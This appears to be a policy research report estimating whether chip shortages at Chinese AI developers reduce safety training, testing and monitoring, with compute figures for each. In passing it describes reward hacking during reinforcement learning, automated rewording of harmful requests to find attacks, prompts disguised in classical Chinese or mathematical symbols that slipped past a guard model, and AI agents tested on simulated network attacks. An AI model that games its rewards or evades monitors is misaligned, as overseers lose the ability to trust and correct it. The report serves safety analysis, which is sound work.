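In November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its export rules, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model. He hoped to move much of its inference to weaker chips and keep most of the best ones for training, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*. Lau expected business customers to find it harder to rent AI chips from Tencent's cloud service.

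By June 2024, Kuaishou, a livestreaming company, had restricted the number of people who could try Kling, its video generation model. Moonshot had warned its chatbot users that computing power might be insufficient at peak hours, and Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line. Lim (2024), in *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, attributes these details to The Information, an American technology news site. ByteDance declined to comment on what it called "market rumors", and the other companies did not immediately respond.

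In 2025 the shortage began to affect the launch of new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July and acknowledged on X a few days later that users were finding it very slow. DeepSeek reportedly put off its next launch to avoid the same problem. Both companies had suffered from the April halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the best-funded Chinese laboratories were still starting training runs similar in scale to Western ones, and the bottleneck was inference. A company can recover the cost of a training run over the life of the model, but not if it loses money on each answer.

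Mint also described the shortage as a reason for Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, since other companies with more chips can then serve the models. If that is right, scarcity indirectly weakens runtime monitoring, because developers can't monitor the copies that other companies run. But scarcity can't be the whole reason for publishing weights, because Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, published the weights of a leading reasoning model that same summer.

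In November 2025 Lau told analysts that Tencent had enough chips for its own use, according to Sun's *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. When chips ran short, he said, the company met its own needs before renting any out, and its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster. "Internal use" presumably covers Tencent's consumer products as well as model training, so we can't tell from his remark how much of the compute Tencent kept for itself went to research of any kind. The same month, a Moonshot executive wrote on Reddit that American rivals had "outnumbered" the company in high-end chips. Moonshot had trained its Kimi K2 Thinking model on the older H800, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025).

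### The squeeze of early 2026

Demand jumped in early 2026 as people began to use AI agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model many times. Agents use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, according to Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and processing each one takes compute. The brokerage CITIC Securities found that weekly token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had risen seven- to eightfold in a year, and Chinese models accounted for much of the increase.

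Moonshot and Zhipu publicly asked for help. In early February, MLex reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot eyes domestic chips as computing shortage deepens* (2026), Moonshot said on social media that it faced an acute computing shortage and invited more providers to join its supplier network. It was also looking for ways to run its systems on Chinese chips. In January, Zhipu cut sales of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, to 20% of their earlier level. It raised the plan's prices by more than 30% on 12 February, and on 21 February, after launching its flagship GLM-5, it appealed to Chinese and foreign GPU providers for support.

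Chips were only part of Zhipu's trouble. The company admitted that it had explained its usage rules badly, released the new model to subscribers too slowly and designed a poor upgrade process for existing customers, according to Lv and Zhang in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. Its shares fell nearly 23% on the next trading day, though MiniMax's also fell over 13% without any such appeal. Listed companies have a strong reason to keep paying customers happy, but skipping a safety test that outsiders never knew about causes no comparable fall in their share price.

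At the end of March the heads of Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi's model team discussed the shortage on a panel in Beijing, which newsletter publisher Trivium China covered in Trivium China's *China’s AI leaders warn of compute crunch* (2026). By late April most of the industry was limiting what it sold. Caixin listed these restrictions and failures:

| Company | What customers or staff lost | When |
|---|---|---|
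| Zhipu | Overloaded service for software developers; refunds to Coding Plan subscribers | By April |
| Moonshot | Overloaded or suspended service for software developers; repeated limits on Kimi users | By April |
| MiniMax | Overloaded or suspended service for software developers | By April |
| DeepSeek | Outage of nearly 12 hours | Late March |
| ByteDance | A phone feature of its Doubao assistant; repeated limits on users | Spring Festival holiday (feature); by April |
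| Alibaba | "Non-essential operations" in the Qwen unit; the basic coding package from Alibaba Cloud | Spring Festival holiday; April |
| Tencent, Baidu | Periodic quotas for heavy users of cloud services | By April |

The Alibaba entry is the only one that concerns work inside a company. Its Qwen unit suspended "non-essential operations" across departments during the February holiday to free computing power for its models. These could have included safety testing, but they could also have been office tools, minor experiments and services that few people use over the holiday. The wording comes from an AI-generated digest that Caixin published with the article, which does not list what stopped. This is the closest case on record to the cut to safety work that the compute-scarcity explanation predicts, but it is too vague to count as an example.

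Export controls weren't the only cause of the shortage either. Caixin also blamed a worldwide lack of the most advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC's new plants will not start production until 2027 or 2028. Anthropic can buy any of these chips, but in April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use its coding product through outside agents such as OpenClaw because they consumed too much compute. Even without export controls, a Chinese company would have had to turn some customers away.

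Turning customers away can leave compute for other work. Suppose a company uses 80 of every 100 accelerators to serve users and the other 20 for training, experiments and testing. If demand rises by a quarter and the company tries to meet all of it, serving users will take all 100. If it raises prices or stops selling subscriptions instead, it keeps some of the 20. The restrictions on customers in early 2026 show that developers would turn away paying customers before they let inference take all their compute, though they might have used everything they kept to train the next model.

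### Assembling the chips for Kimi K3

Moonshot got through a chip shortage without cancelling Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. The Information reported that Moonshot used Nvidia Blackwell chips in the data centres of two Chinese companies, neither of which had enough. Moonshot had to work out how to connect eight-chip servers across different data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The news site Semafor likewise described Moonshot as combining capacity from several cloud providers.

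Bloomberg, however, reported that Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, a substantial part of Moonshot's total compute, according to The Next Web. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied that but did not deny the deal. Moonshot may have used different clusters for different stages of the work, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

According to The Information, the shortage took up engineering time at Moonshot. Links between buildings are much slower than links inside one, so engineers have to reorganise the computation to keep the chips from sitting idle. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an Asia Society report on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes engineers similarly spending time adapting models to Chinese chips. Scarcity might reduce safety work even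 if that work needed hardly any chips, because an engineer who is rewriting training software for Huawei hardware can't build a safety test at the same time. This is plausible, but the accounts of Kimi K3 don't mention it.

### After the remote-access rule

The American rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, and reports of delays at three developers followed within two weeks. Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size.

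A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expected the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. The source estimated that without the overseas computing K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027, and said that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has stepped up its search for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

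Safeguards against distillation, which have nothing to do with chips, also contributed to these delays. In distillation, a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable model, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers itself. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation, and it attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation harder. One of Reuters' sources said these safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was late, and another said they had also slowed Moonshot, which turned to models from Google and Meta instead. Moonshot has denied that K3 owes its performance to distillation.

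The timing helps separate the two causes, at least for Zhipu. When November ended, the rule had been in force for less than two weeks and existing suppliers were still in their 90-day grace period, so the rule can hardly explain why a model due in November was not ready. The safeguards against distillation better explain the missed date, and the rule matters more for the forecast of a 2027 launch. Moonshot's twelve-month interval is also a forecast, and it assumes a complete loss of overseas access, which will not happen if BIS grants some licences.

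Tencent's warning is easier to attribute, because Lau made it himself and tied it to the rule. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that he told analysts on 18 November the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model in the near term. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* quotes him as saying on the same call that it "sets everyone back in China". Tencent still had money to spend, and its capital spending rose from 52.8 billion yuan in the June quarter to 81.4 billion yuan in the September quarter.

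Four people told Reuters in early December that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia hardware and was considering shifting up to half its budget, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The sources doubted Chinese chipmakers could meet the demand.

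Training delays could leave less or more time for safety testing. Much of the testing has to wait until the model is nearly finished, so testers lose time if training overruns and the company keeps its launch date. If the company postpones the launch, they may keep their time or even gain some. The accounts of Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all concern training and training data, and none of the sources mentioned testing.

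### What researchers say about their own compute

At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of compute into research for the next generation of models. At Alibaba, he said, "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). "Delivery" probably means serving Alibaba's cloud customers and its own products, though it could include finishing models the company had promised.

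Lin also said that in its early days the Qwen team lacked the compute to run every pre-training experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion, which needs roughly a quarter of the compute for each token. A developer could compare refusal-training methods on a small model in the same way, then apply the best one once to the full model. This works much less well for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a small model may fail to plan a cyberattack that the large one could carry out. Testers therefore have to run the large one.

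Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave compute less weight at the same event. He called chip production a bottleneck, especially the machines that print circuits onto chips, and said Chinese businesses were less willing to pay for software. But he thought the core problem might be that too few people in China take risks on unproven research. Once someone has shown that an idea works, he said, Chinese teams can reproduce it with very few GPUs. If he is right, Chinese developers should be able to copy published safety methods with few GPUs, and a lack of chips would not explain a failure to do so.

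Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open language models, visited most of the leading Chinese AI labs in the spring of 2026. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, published in Interconnects in May, he reported "desperation for more Nvidia chips". Researchers told him that Nvidia hardware was the standard for training. He concluded that the shortage was limiting everyone's progress and that the labs would clearly buy more if they could. The researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips and other alternatives for inference, and a great many labs had access to Huawei hardware.

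Lambert also asked about the long-term social risks of AI. Far fewer of the Chinese researchers than American ones had developed opinions on these risks or wanted to influence them. They saw their job as building the best model. Lambert first attributed this to humility, but later corrected the passage to say that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that an engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelmed broader thinking about society and morality there.

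Lambert's notes are useful because he wasn't testing the compute-scarcity explanation. He heard constant complaints about chips and little interest in long-term risk, but he reported no one linking the two, such as by saying that a shortage had kept them from testing a model. He may not have asked directly about safety tests, and a few days of visits can't show everything a company does. But one might expect researchers who felt that a lack of chips was forcing them to neglect safety to have said so when he asked about risk.

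### The claim that constrained laboratories cut corners

The most direct testimony that scarce compute reduces safety work comes from the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, wrote that several people he spoke to in China argued that American restrictions can undermine safety by leaving developers with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. Several said that if the United States really cared about safety it would make more compute available, since "resource-constrained labs are more likely to cut corners". These people are much closer to the companies than most Western analysts.

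These people also want the controls lifted. Export controls and blacklists had become their main grievance against Washington, ahead of tariffs, and the request Graylin heard most often was to remove Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. An appeal to safety makes this request sound better to an American audience. The argument may still be true, but it needs support from someone with less to gain, or from details that others could check.

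Graylin doesn't name the speakers or their employers, and he quotes nobody describing a test that a developer dropped, a safety training run that it shortened or a model that it released with less checking than planned. The lack of an example is only weak evidence against the claim. Someone who wanted the controls lifted would have had a much better argument with an example, but an employee who gave one would be admitting that the company had released a model without a check it considered necessary, which could cause trouble with customers and regulators.

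Other things Graylin heard about safety are harder to reconcile with the claim. He found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. They follow the government's rules and already consider them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Developers paid fairly little attention to misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the risk of losing control of an AI system was largely absent from their priorities.

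If this is accurate, a shortage of chips could do only limited damage to safety work. Developers must run the compulsory content-security tests whatever else they cut. They could drop voluntary tests for dangerous capabilities, but the shortage would matter mainly at companies that wanted to run those tests and lacked the compute. Graylin's summary leaves unclear whether his contacts had those companies in mind or meant that developers were skimping on the compulsory tests.

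Graylin also judged that compute scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis", since Chinese laboratories had reorganised their work around it. They still wanted more high-end chips. At the time, they could still train on rented Blackwell chips outside China, as they did for most of their leading models. The remote-access rule has since put much of that at risk. The July testimony therefore describes a milder shortage than the one developers face now, and someone interviewed in early 2027 might report that a test had been dropped.

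Developers find Chinese chips most useful for inference, and safety testing and monitoring are mostly inference. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that the company could run its more efficient models on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, The Straits Times reported. A developer that lacks Nvidia chips for its next training run could therefore still test its most recent model on Huawei hardware. But someone would first have to adapt the model to run on those chips, and the tests would use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. Graylin also noted that Huawei's method of linking many weaker chips into one large system helps training more than it lowers the cost of inference.

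Outside institutions can do some of this testing. In his part of the Asia Society report, Paul Triolo describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, an evaluation system with hundreds of tests, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has developed ForesightSafety Bench, which covers catastrophic risks. These institutions can download any model whose weights are public and test it on their own chips, so a shortage at the developer would not stop them. But to test a model before release, they need the developer to hand it over. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory has the legal authority to demand access to unpublished models from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a release.

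## How much compute safety training needs

The people in China who told Graylin that resource-constrained laboratories cut corners did not estimate how much work was at risk. Published figures allow a rough estimate for safety training, mostly because DeepSeek has reported the Nvidia H800 GPU-hours behind two of its models. Teaching R1 to refuse harmful requests appears to have taken well under 1% of the compute that went into the model. Adversarial training can take far more, and so can the experiments a team runs before it settles on a method.

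### Generating and filtering examples

*SafeWork-R1* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B for safety, describes how the lab built its sets of safety examples. For a set about conflicts between values, experts from the humanities and social sciences helped list situations, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the list into detailed scenarios. Models and human reviewers then filtered the results, keeping 80,000 of 140,000 samples.

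Alibaba's Qwen team worked on a larger scale, collecting 1.19 million samples for Qwen3Guard, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3Guard is a family of small models that classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Because models with safety training rarely write anything harmful, the team got its unsafe answers from base models, which have had no such training. The team then labeled the samples by a vote among several large Qwen models, and on a test set these labels closely matched those of human annotators.

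The best clue to how much compute safety data takes is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where DeepSeek reports using 5,000 GPU-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, about 805,000 samples averaging 5,355 tokens. That is 4.3 billion tokens, or about 1.2 GPU-hours per million tokens kept. Most of the samples were mathematics and code, so this rate is only a rough guide for safety data. At that rate, 100,000 safety examples of 1,420 tokens each, the average length of DeepSeek's general-purpose samples, would take about 165 GPU-hours. Human labelling could easily cost more than that compute.

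### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the desired answer to each example, one token at a time. The compute required depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which it built R1, needed 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens in pre-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Three passes over the 100,000 safety examples would be 426 million tokens, which at the same rate would take 77 GPU-hours, or nine minutes on 512 chips. Fine-tuning may use the chips less efficiently than pre-training, but even with ten times the GPU-hours it would take an hour and a half.

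Qwen3Guard needed more rounds of training because the team used models to improve its labels. To find borderline cases, the team split the data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to flag text and one inclined to let it pass. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked the samples they disagreed on as controversial. It later split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct wrong labels.

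Even so, the compute was probably small. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest Qwen3Guard model has 8 billion parameters, so one pass over 1.19 million samples would take about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP if the samples average 1,000 tokens. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in this kind of training. At that speed, one pass would take 46 to 107 GPU-hours, and ten passes would take at most about 1,100.

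Chinese developers of guard models also don't seem to have used data sparingly. A table in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark paper for reasoning models, lists 13,997 training samples for Meta's first LlamaGuard (2023) and 10,500 for Google's ShieldGemma (2024). YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard model built on Qwen-3, had 2.8 million. The comparison is uneven because the table has no figures for Meta's later guard models or OpenAI's.

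### Reinforcement learning with a safety reward

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than fine-tuning because the model has to write its own training material. For each question, the model produces several answers, another model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The developer then repeats the cycle with the updated model. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning because so much of the work is inference. On that assumption, the same number of operations takes roughly twice as many GPU-hours as in fine-tuning.

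DeepSeek labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and used them to train a safety reward model for R1. The reward model had R1's architecture plus a part that outputs a score. It trained on the data once, using at most 8,192 tokens per sample. That is at most 868 million tokens, which would take roughly 160 GPU-hours at V3's pre-training rate.

The reinforcement learning itself took more compute. DeepSeek used 41,000 GPU-hours to turn the V3 base model into R1, in addition to the 101,000 it had used for an experimental predecessor, R1-Zero. The last stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the final 400. If this stage had taken all 41,000 GPU-hours, and every step had taken the same amount, those 400 steps would have taken about 9,600. This is probably too high, because the 41,000 also cover earlier stages. DeepSeek's general questions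 included 12,000 about harmlessness and 66,000 about helpfulness. Dividing the 9,600 GPU-hours in that proportion gives about 1,500 for safety, or 1% of R1's post-training, including R1-Zero.

DeepSeek said it stopped at 400 steps because more training with these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to please the scorer without giving better answers. Its documented example involved the helpfulness reward, but the same limit applied to the safety reward. In this case, more chips would not have led the company to train longer with the rewards it had. DeepSeek also avoided reward models for mathematics and code, mainly because of reward hacking but also because retraining them takes substantial computing resources.

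Shanghai AI Laboratory's figures are higher. It trained a 7-billion-parameter version of SafeWork-R1 on 512 A800 chips. Each step took 1,486 seconds, of which 243 went to writing answers, 829 to updating the model, and 414 to running the models that judged the answers and to other supporting computation. One step therefore used about 211 GPU-hours, and 1,000 steps would use 211,000, more than all of R1's post-training. R1-Zero's steps took about 10 GPU-hours each, though a step may not involve the same amount of work in the two systems. The laboratory was also training the model for general ability and factual knowledge, so only part of this compute went to safety.

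The laboratory's own training system cut the time for the same step by 39% compared with OpenRLHF, which took 2,433 seconds, and by 18% compared with verl, which took 1,820. Both are widely used open-source training systems. A developer short of chips can save some compute by improving its software, if it can spare the engineers.

### Searching for attacks

Adversarial training is the part of safety training most likely to run into a shortage of chips. The ten-step search described earlier made training take about eleven times as much compute, and searching for harmful wording can take much more. An automated attacker rewrites a request, the model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to try again. Most attempts fail, but they all use compute. Once the model has learned to resist the attacks that worked, the attacker has to look for new ones.

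Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmful requests, and the attacker tries 500 rewordings of each, with answers of 500 tokens. The model has to write 2.5 billion tokens, which takes about 2,900 GPU-hours at DeepSeek's data-creation rate, not counting the judge. Training the model on the best attack for each request, with the same answer length and three passes, then takes about 3 GPU-hours, or about a thousandth as much compute as the search.

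Twenty rounds of search would take 58,000 GPU-hours, or 2% of V3's final training run. With 10,000 rewordings per request, the same twenty rounds would take 1.16 million GPU-hours, or 42%. DeepSeek's rate includes answers it discarded, so it may overstate the compute needed to generate text, but the number of attempts affects the total much more. A search has no obvious end point, so a developer with more compute can always search further.

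SafeWork-R1 offers some evidence that the compute needed for adversarial search affects decisions. Shanghai AI Laboratory rewrote harmful requests automatically, replacing words with synonyms and rearranging sentences, instead of training an attacker to discover dangerous prompts. The paper describes this as "avoiding the cost of adversarial search". The method still seems to have been useful. The share of harmless answers under single-message attacks rose from 79% for the Qwen model to 95%, though the judge was the laboratory's own safety verifier, which also supplied rewards in training.

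This is a rare case in which a Chinese developer gives cost as a reason for choosing one safety method over another. The developer doesn't mention export controls, and a well-supplied laboratory might make the same choice if the cheaper method worked well enough. But the case shows how a compute shortage could affect the quality of safety training without stopping it.

### Repeating the work for each release

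Developers can't do safety training just once. Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a model's safety performance tends to deteriorate when the model is trained further on complex tasks, so the laboratory trained for general ability first, then for safety and general ability together. A developer that later improves the same model's coding may have to repeat the safety stage, and each new pre-trained model needs its own.

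Developers can reuse some safety work from one release to the next. DeepSeek based its reward models for R1 on the process it had developed for V3, and it reused some of V3's fine-tuning data. Requests for help with a bomb also change little between releases. Because the model itself changes, however, the developer has to generate new answers for reinforcement learning and repeat any search for attacks.

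Small guard models take much less compute to update. Sangfor, a Chinese cybersecurity company, deployed one in March 2026 with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on about 200,000 records. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the company monitored the traffic from April to June and selected six threats that had slipped past the model, including requests rewritten in classical Chinese or disguised with mathematical symbols. Sangfor then trained six successive versions to deal with them. If a record averages 1,000 tokens, a full pass over the original data takes between two and four GPU-hours. Even a small company can do that every day if it has people to find the attacks.

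### A worked example with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is old now, but its published compute figures are still useful for judging scale. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, and extending how much text the model could handle at once took another 119,000. All post-training, including any safety training, took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total.

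If DeepSeek had reserved 1% of the final run for safety training, it would have used 27,880 GPU-hours, worth about $56,000, and occupied the cluster for 14 hours. Reserving 10% would have used 278,800 GPU-hours, worth $558,000, and taken a little under six days. The 1% figure is more than five times what DeepSeek spent on all of V3's post-training, and the 10% figure is nearly twice what it spent on R1's.

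Some people have questioned whether DeepSeek's numbers are reliable, and Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). But the general scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to the reported figure. If DeepSeek did understate the total, a fixed amount of safety training would be an even smaller share of the true total.

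The same calculation works for R1, using the training details in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). R1's post-training used 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the estimate uses the 20,000-chip cluster that Bloomberg reported and assumes the 90-day run shown in the table.

| Training | GPU-hours | Chips | Time for 1% | Time for 10% |
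|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.788 million | 2,048 | 14 hours | 5.7 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training only | 147,000 | 512 | 3 hours | 29 hours |
| Kimi K3, if the run lasted 90 days | 43.2 million | 20,000 | 22 hours | 9 days |

If a developer uses the same chips for the training run and for safety training, one per cent of a run that lasts two or three months takes between half a day and a day, whatever the size of the cluster. But the GPU-hours grow, from 27,880 for V3 to 432,000 for the K3 example, and a developer renting chips would have to pay for them.

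Safety training would also use a small share of a company's compute over a year. The developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents described earlier had 5.4 million GPU-hours a month left after serving users. If it released four models of V3's size in a year and used 1% of each one's training compute for safety, that would take 0.17% of the remaining GPU-hours. At 10%, it would take 1.7%. A shortage of chips alone would hardly force a company to give up safety training.

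### The growing share of post-training

Pre-training took 96% of the compute in V3's final run, but leading American laboratories now divide their compute very differently. In ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training accounted for about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. SemiAnalysis projected that this share would reach 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%.

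Safety training doesn't have to grow as fast as the rest of post-training. DeepSeek's post-training went from 5,000 GPU-hours for V3 to 147,000 for R1, but most of the increase came from teaching the model to reason about mathematics, code and logic, which doesn't require 29 times as many examples of refusals. If safety training did take a constant tenth of post-training, its share of these companies' compute would have risen from 0.5% to 5.5%, which is large enough to matter in a budget.

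Some safety training probably takes more compute for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot can learn to refuse from a short question and answer. An agent that uses a computer for an hour may do something harmful only after hundreds of steps, so each training example uses far more tokens, because the developer has to generate the whole sequence and a judge has to read it.

When nearly all the compute went into pre-training, safety training came afterwards and took little compute away from it. Now much of the work that makes a model more capable also happens in post-training, where it uses the same chips as safety training in the same weeks before release, and often the same engineers. A team short of compute therefore has to choose more directly between another round of safety training and another round of training on coding tasks.

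The SemiAnalysis estimate covers two American companies, and its figure for late 2026 is a projection. Chinese developers may divide their compute differently, particularly if distillation lets them do less reinforcement learning.

### Experiments, staff and delay

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. These can cost more than the final run, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

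Safety training also requires experiments to compare data sets and reward models, and to check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests. Trying 20 full-size versions of V3's safety training, each using 1% of the final run's compute, would take 557,600 GPU-hours, or 11 days on the whole cluster. A team short of chips might try only five versions and release a model with worse safeguards. It could save compute by experimenting on a smaller model first, as DeepSeek did for R1 with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips.

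Capabilities experiments also add to the company's total compute use, so the safety share rises less than one would expect from the raw figures. If a developer uses four times as much compute on other experiments as on a final run the size of V3's, the 20 versions amount to about 4% of its research compute. Qian writes that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, and this presumably affects safety researchers as much as others.

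Each failed run adds a little to the compute that safety training needs. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version during V3's pre-training, but reinforcement learning is less predictable. If a model learns to exploit its safety reward, the team may have to discard the result and repeat the stage. A discarded stage that used 1% as much compute as V3's run would waste 14 hours of the cluster's time.

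Staff may be harder to find than GPU-hours. Shanghai AI Laboratory needed experts to define the situations it trained on and people to sort model answers into six classes, from a safe refusal to an unsafe answer. According to Qian, DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A company that small might do little safety work because it has few people to do it, even if it has spare chips.

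The 14 hours and six days in the V3 example also cover only machine time. A team trains the model, tests it, finds gaps or needless refusals, collects new examples and trains again. If each cycle took a week, including one day of training, four cycles would delay the release by four weeks, a long time for a company like Moonshot that releases a major model every six months. Doubling the number of chips would save about two days.

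## How much compute safety testing and monitoring need

Running a list of safety test questions takes a few GPU-hours of inference. A dangerous-capability evaluation, in which the model works as an agent over many steps, takes about the same amount of compute whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million, although longer tasks and more attempts increase it. Monitoring takes more compute with every message users send, so a chip shortage threatens it most.

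### Question-and-answer tests

The simplest safety test gives a model a list of harmful requests and uses a second model to judge whether the first refused. If a developer tests 10,000 requests and the answers average 1,000 tokens, the model has to write 10 million tokens, which takes about 12 GPU-hours at the rate DeepSeek reported for generating training data. Even if judging the answers doubles that, the test would take less than a minute on the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

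Broad test suites need more compute. In 2022 a Stanford team released HELM, which tested each model on 42 kinds of task. Testing one model cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees, or took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for models the team ran itself, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face. The upper figure of 4,200 GPU-hours is 0.15% of the compute used in V3's final training run. Other researchers later found that they could rank the models in nearly the same order with a hundredth or less of the compute. Safety testers can't always take that shortcut, because they may be looking for the rare question that a model answers badly.

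Developers also test many unfinished versions of a model. For very small models, repeated testing can take more compute than training. For a model of V3's size, running the 10,000 requests on 100 versions would take 2,400 GPU-hours, less than 0.1% of the final training run, so a shortage of chips is not a plausible reason for skipping these tests.

### Tests with agents

An agent test takes many more tokens because the model rereads its history at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 200-step run adds only 200,000 tokens, but the model processes about 20 million in total. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance work, about 97% of the tokens were input. Companies that sell access to models charge much less for text they have just processed. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents diagnose faults, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5 per million new input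 tokens and $0.50 per million repeated ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the most useful figures on the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts at hacking tasks with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security firm Irregular ran its own tests in parallel, limiting agents to 1,000 turns, and paid under $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for most hard ones and nearly $100 for a few.

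The total compute for an evaluation depends on the number of tasks and attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI set of 71 hacking tasks with five attempts at each, or 355 attempts per model. These would cost $3,550 at $10 per attempt, or $21,300 at $60. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, $3,550 buys 1,775 GPU-hours, or 52 minutes on the cluster used to train V3. That probably overstates the compute, since the price per attempt also covers the provider's other costs and any profit.

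A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts. That chance falls to 35% with ten attempts and 4% with thirty. A developer that wants to rule out rare successes therefore needs about thirty attempts per task instead of five, which would raise the average bill for the 71 tasks to $21,300.

AISI uses larger token budgets for longer tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI gave an Anthropic model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack three times. Each attempt could use 100 million tokens, so testing one model on this task could use a billion. That would cost $200 to $1,200 at 20 cents to $1.20 per million tokens, the range implied by AISI's earlier costs.

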